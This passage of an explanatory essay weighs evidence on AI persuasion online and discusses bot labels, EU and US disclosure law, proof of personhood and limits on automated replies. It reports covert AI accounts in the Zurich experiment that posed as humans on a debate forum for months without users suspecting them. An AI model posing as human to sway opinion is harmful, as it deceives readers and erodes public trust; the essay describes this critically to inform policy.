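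The chatbot texts are the best evidence for weak effects. If every voter who responded had moved by 12.9 points, the AI's initial effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up group, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would be about 0.2 points. The campaign's disappointing results can therefore be consistent with the experiments, because a smaller share of people paid attention to the campaign. The stealth experiment, which did measure opinions carefully, also found very little effect on people who were trying to do something else.

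The election result is much weaker evidence. An advertisement with AI-generated pictures isn't a conversation with an AI. Campaigns would also have spent the money on ordinary advertising otherwise, so only the difference in effect between the two kinds of advertising would change the vote. Polls can be off by four points for many reasons, and an error that size could easily hide such a small difference.

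The failed influence operations are also weak evidence about the risk, because OpenAI can report only the ones it catches, and a successful operator would try not to be noticed. Tadepalli's figures on how little those operations spread come from OpenAI's first report, in 2024, when the models were far weaker.

The Zurich experiment provides evidence for both sides. According to the researchers, nobody on the forum suspected AI in four months, and the moderators learned of the accounts only because the team told them. Not having noticed AI accounts is therefore weak evidence that there are none. But these accounts succeeded on a forum where people had come looking for arguments, so they never had to compete for attention, which is Simon's point. Reddit's systems also did better than its users at catching the accounts. By the time of the announcement, Reddit had removed all but 13 of the roughly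 34 accounts for breaking its terms.

So the effects on people scrolling past are probably weak. The sceptics' evidence is much less relevant to places where people want to be argued with, or where they summon an AI by tagging Grok, and nobody has good measurements there. Failed persuasion can also do harm, and Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, worries less about swung elections than about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

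### Bot labels and disclosure law

Labelling the accounts as bots would have prevented most of the harm on r/changemyview, but labels put only honest operators at a disadvantage. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an openly labelled AI account that commented on YouTube videos about dieting and the "manosphere", a loose group of online communities concerned with men's grievances. The paper reports that YouTube removed many of the account's first comments, perhaps because they contained links or were labelled as coming from a bot. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left. Readers of labelled fact-checks have mostly been less dismissive, so the reaction may depend on whether the bot is there to inform people or to argue with them.

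Labelling bots as AI doesn't solve manufactured consensus unless the labels also name the operator, because ten labelled bots run by one operator could still look like ten organisations that agree. Jaidka and Ahmed add that disclosure doesn't address how an AI builds credibility, for instance by citing many sources that few readers will check.

The law requires some disclosure, but mostly to people who deal with a bot directly. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, whose main disclosure duties apply from August 2026, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This should protect the man in the hospital thread. It is less clear that it protects the two thousand readers, because they don't interact with the AI themselves.

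A second duty in Article 50 covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator who glances at each comment before posting it might try to use that exception. The Act also bans AI that purposefully manipulates people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. This would be hard to prove for a comment that shifted readers' views by half a point.

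American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence how they vote. A covert account that argues about hospital admissions, or about immigration in a year without an election, could fall outside it. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots in trade and commerce, so it wouldn't apply to such an account.

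### Limiting fake accounts and excess replies

Proof of personhood, which lets users show that they are human without necessarily giving their name, targets fake crowds more directly. If each person can hold only one verified account, ten verified accounts that agree must belong to ten different people. Schroeder and colleagues think stronger proof of identity is among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They also note that millions of people lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely, so any such system would have to let verified users post anonymously. Even then, a verified user could still post text written by an LLM.

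Limits on automated replies would help reduce crowding out. A sensible rule might allow each operator one automated reply per thread, and only on posts that already have a large audience, as several of Civilbot's readers asked. Limiting each account instead would achieve little, because the operator could open more accounts.

Enforcing a limit on each operator requires detecting coordination between accounts. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look at how accounts behave rather than what they say, so that nobody has to rule on what is true. But real people coordinate too. Members of #jagärhar agree on which threads to answer and turn up together, and a detector could easily misclassify them as a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues therefore ask for public audits of the detectors. They also expect attackers to keep adapting.

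They are warier of using bots to counter bots. Well-meaning operators who use impersonation or stir up outrage add to the manipulation they oppose, and a government could use official counter-speech bots to suppress dissent. Any such bots should be clearly labeled, independently overseen, and used only where someone has verified manipulation, which would rule out a bot that replies to every post matching a search.

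Most of these proposals rely on guesses about how many people read automated replies and how the replies affect them. Platforms have records that could replace those guesses. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to press companies to share data with independent researchers in ways that protect privacy. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers ask the largest platforms for internal data to study risks to public debate. A useful first request would be anonymised counts of how many people opened the replies under posts that bots had answered, and how many of those people then shared the post anyway.
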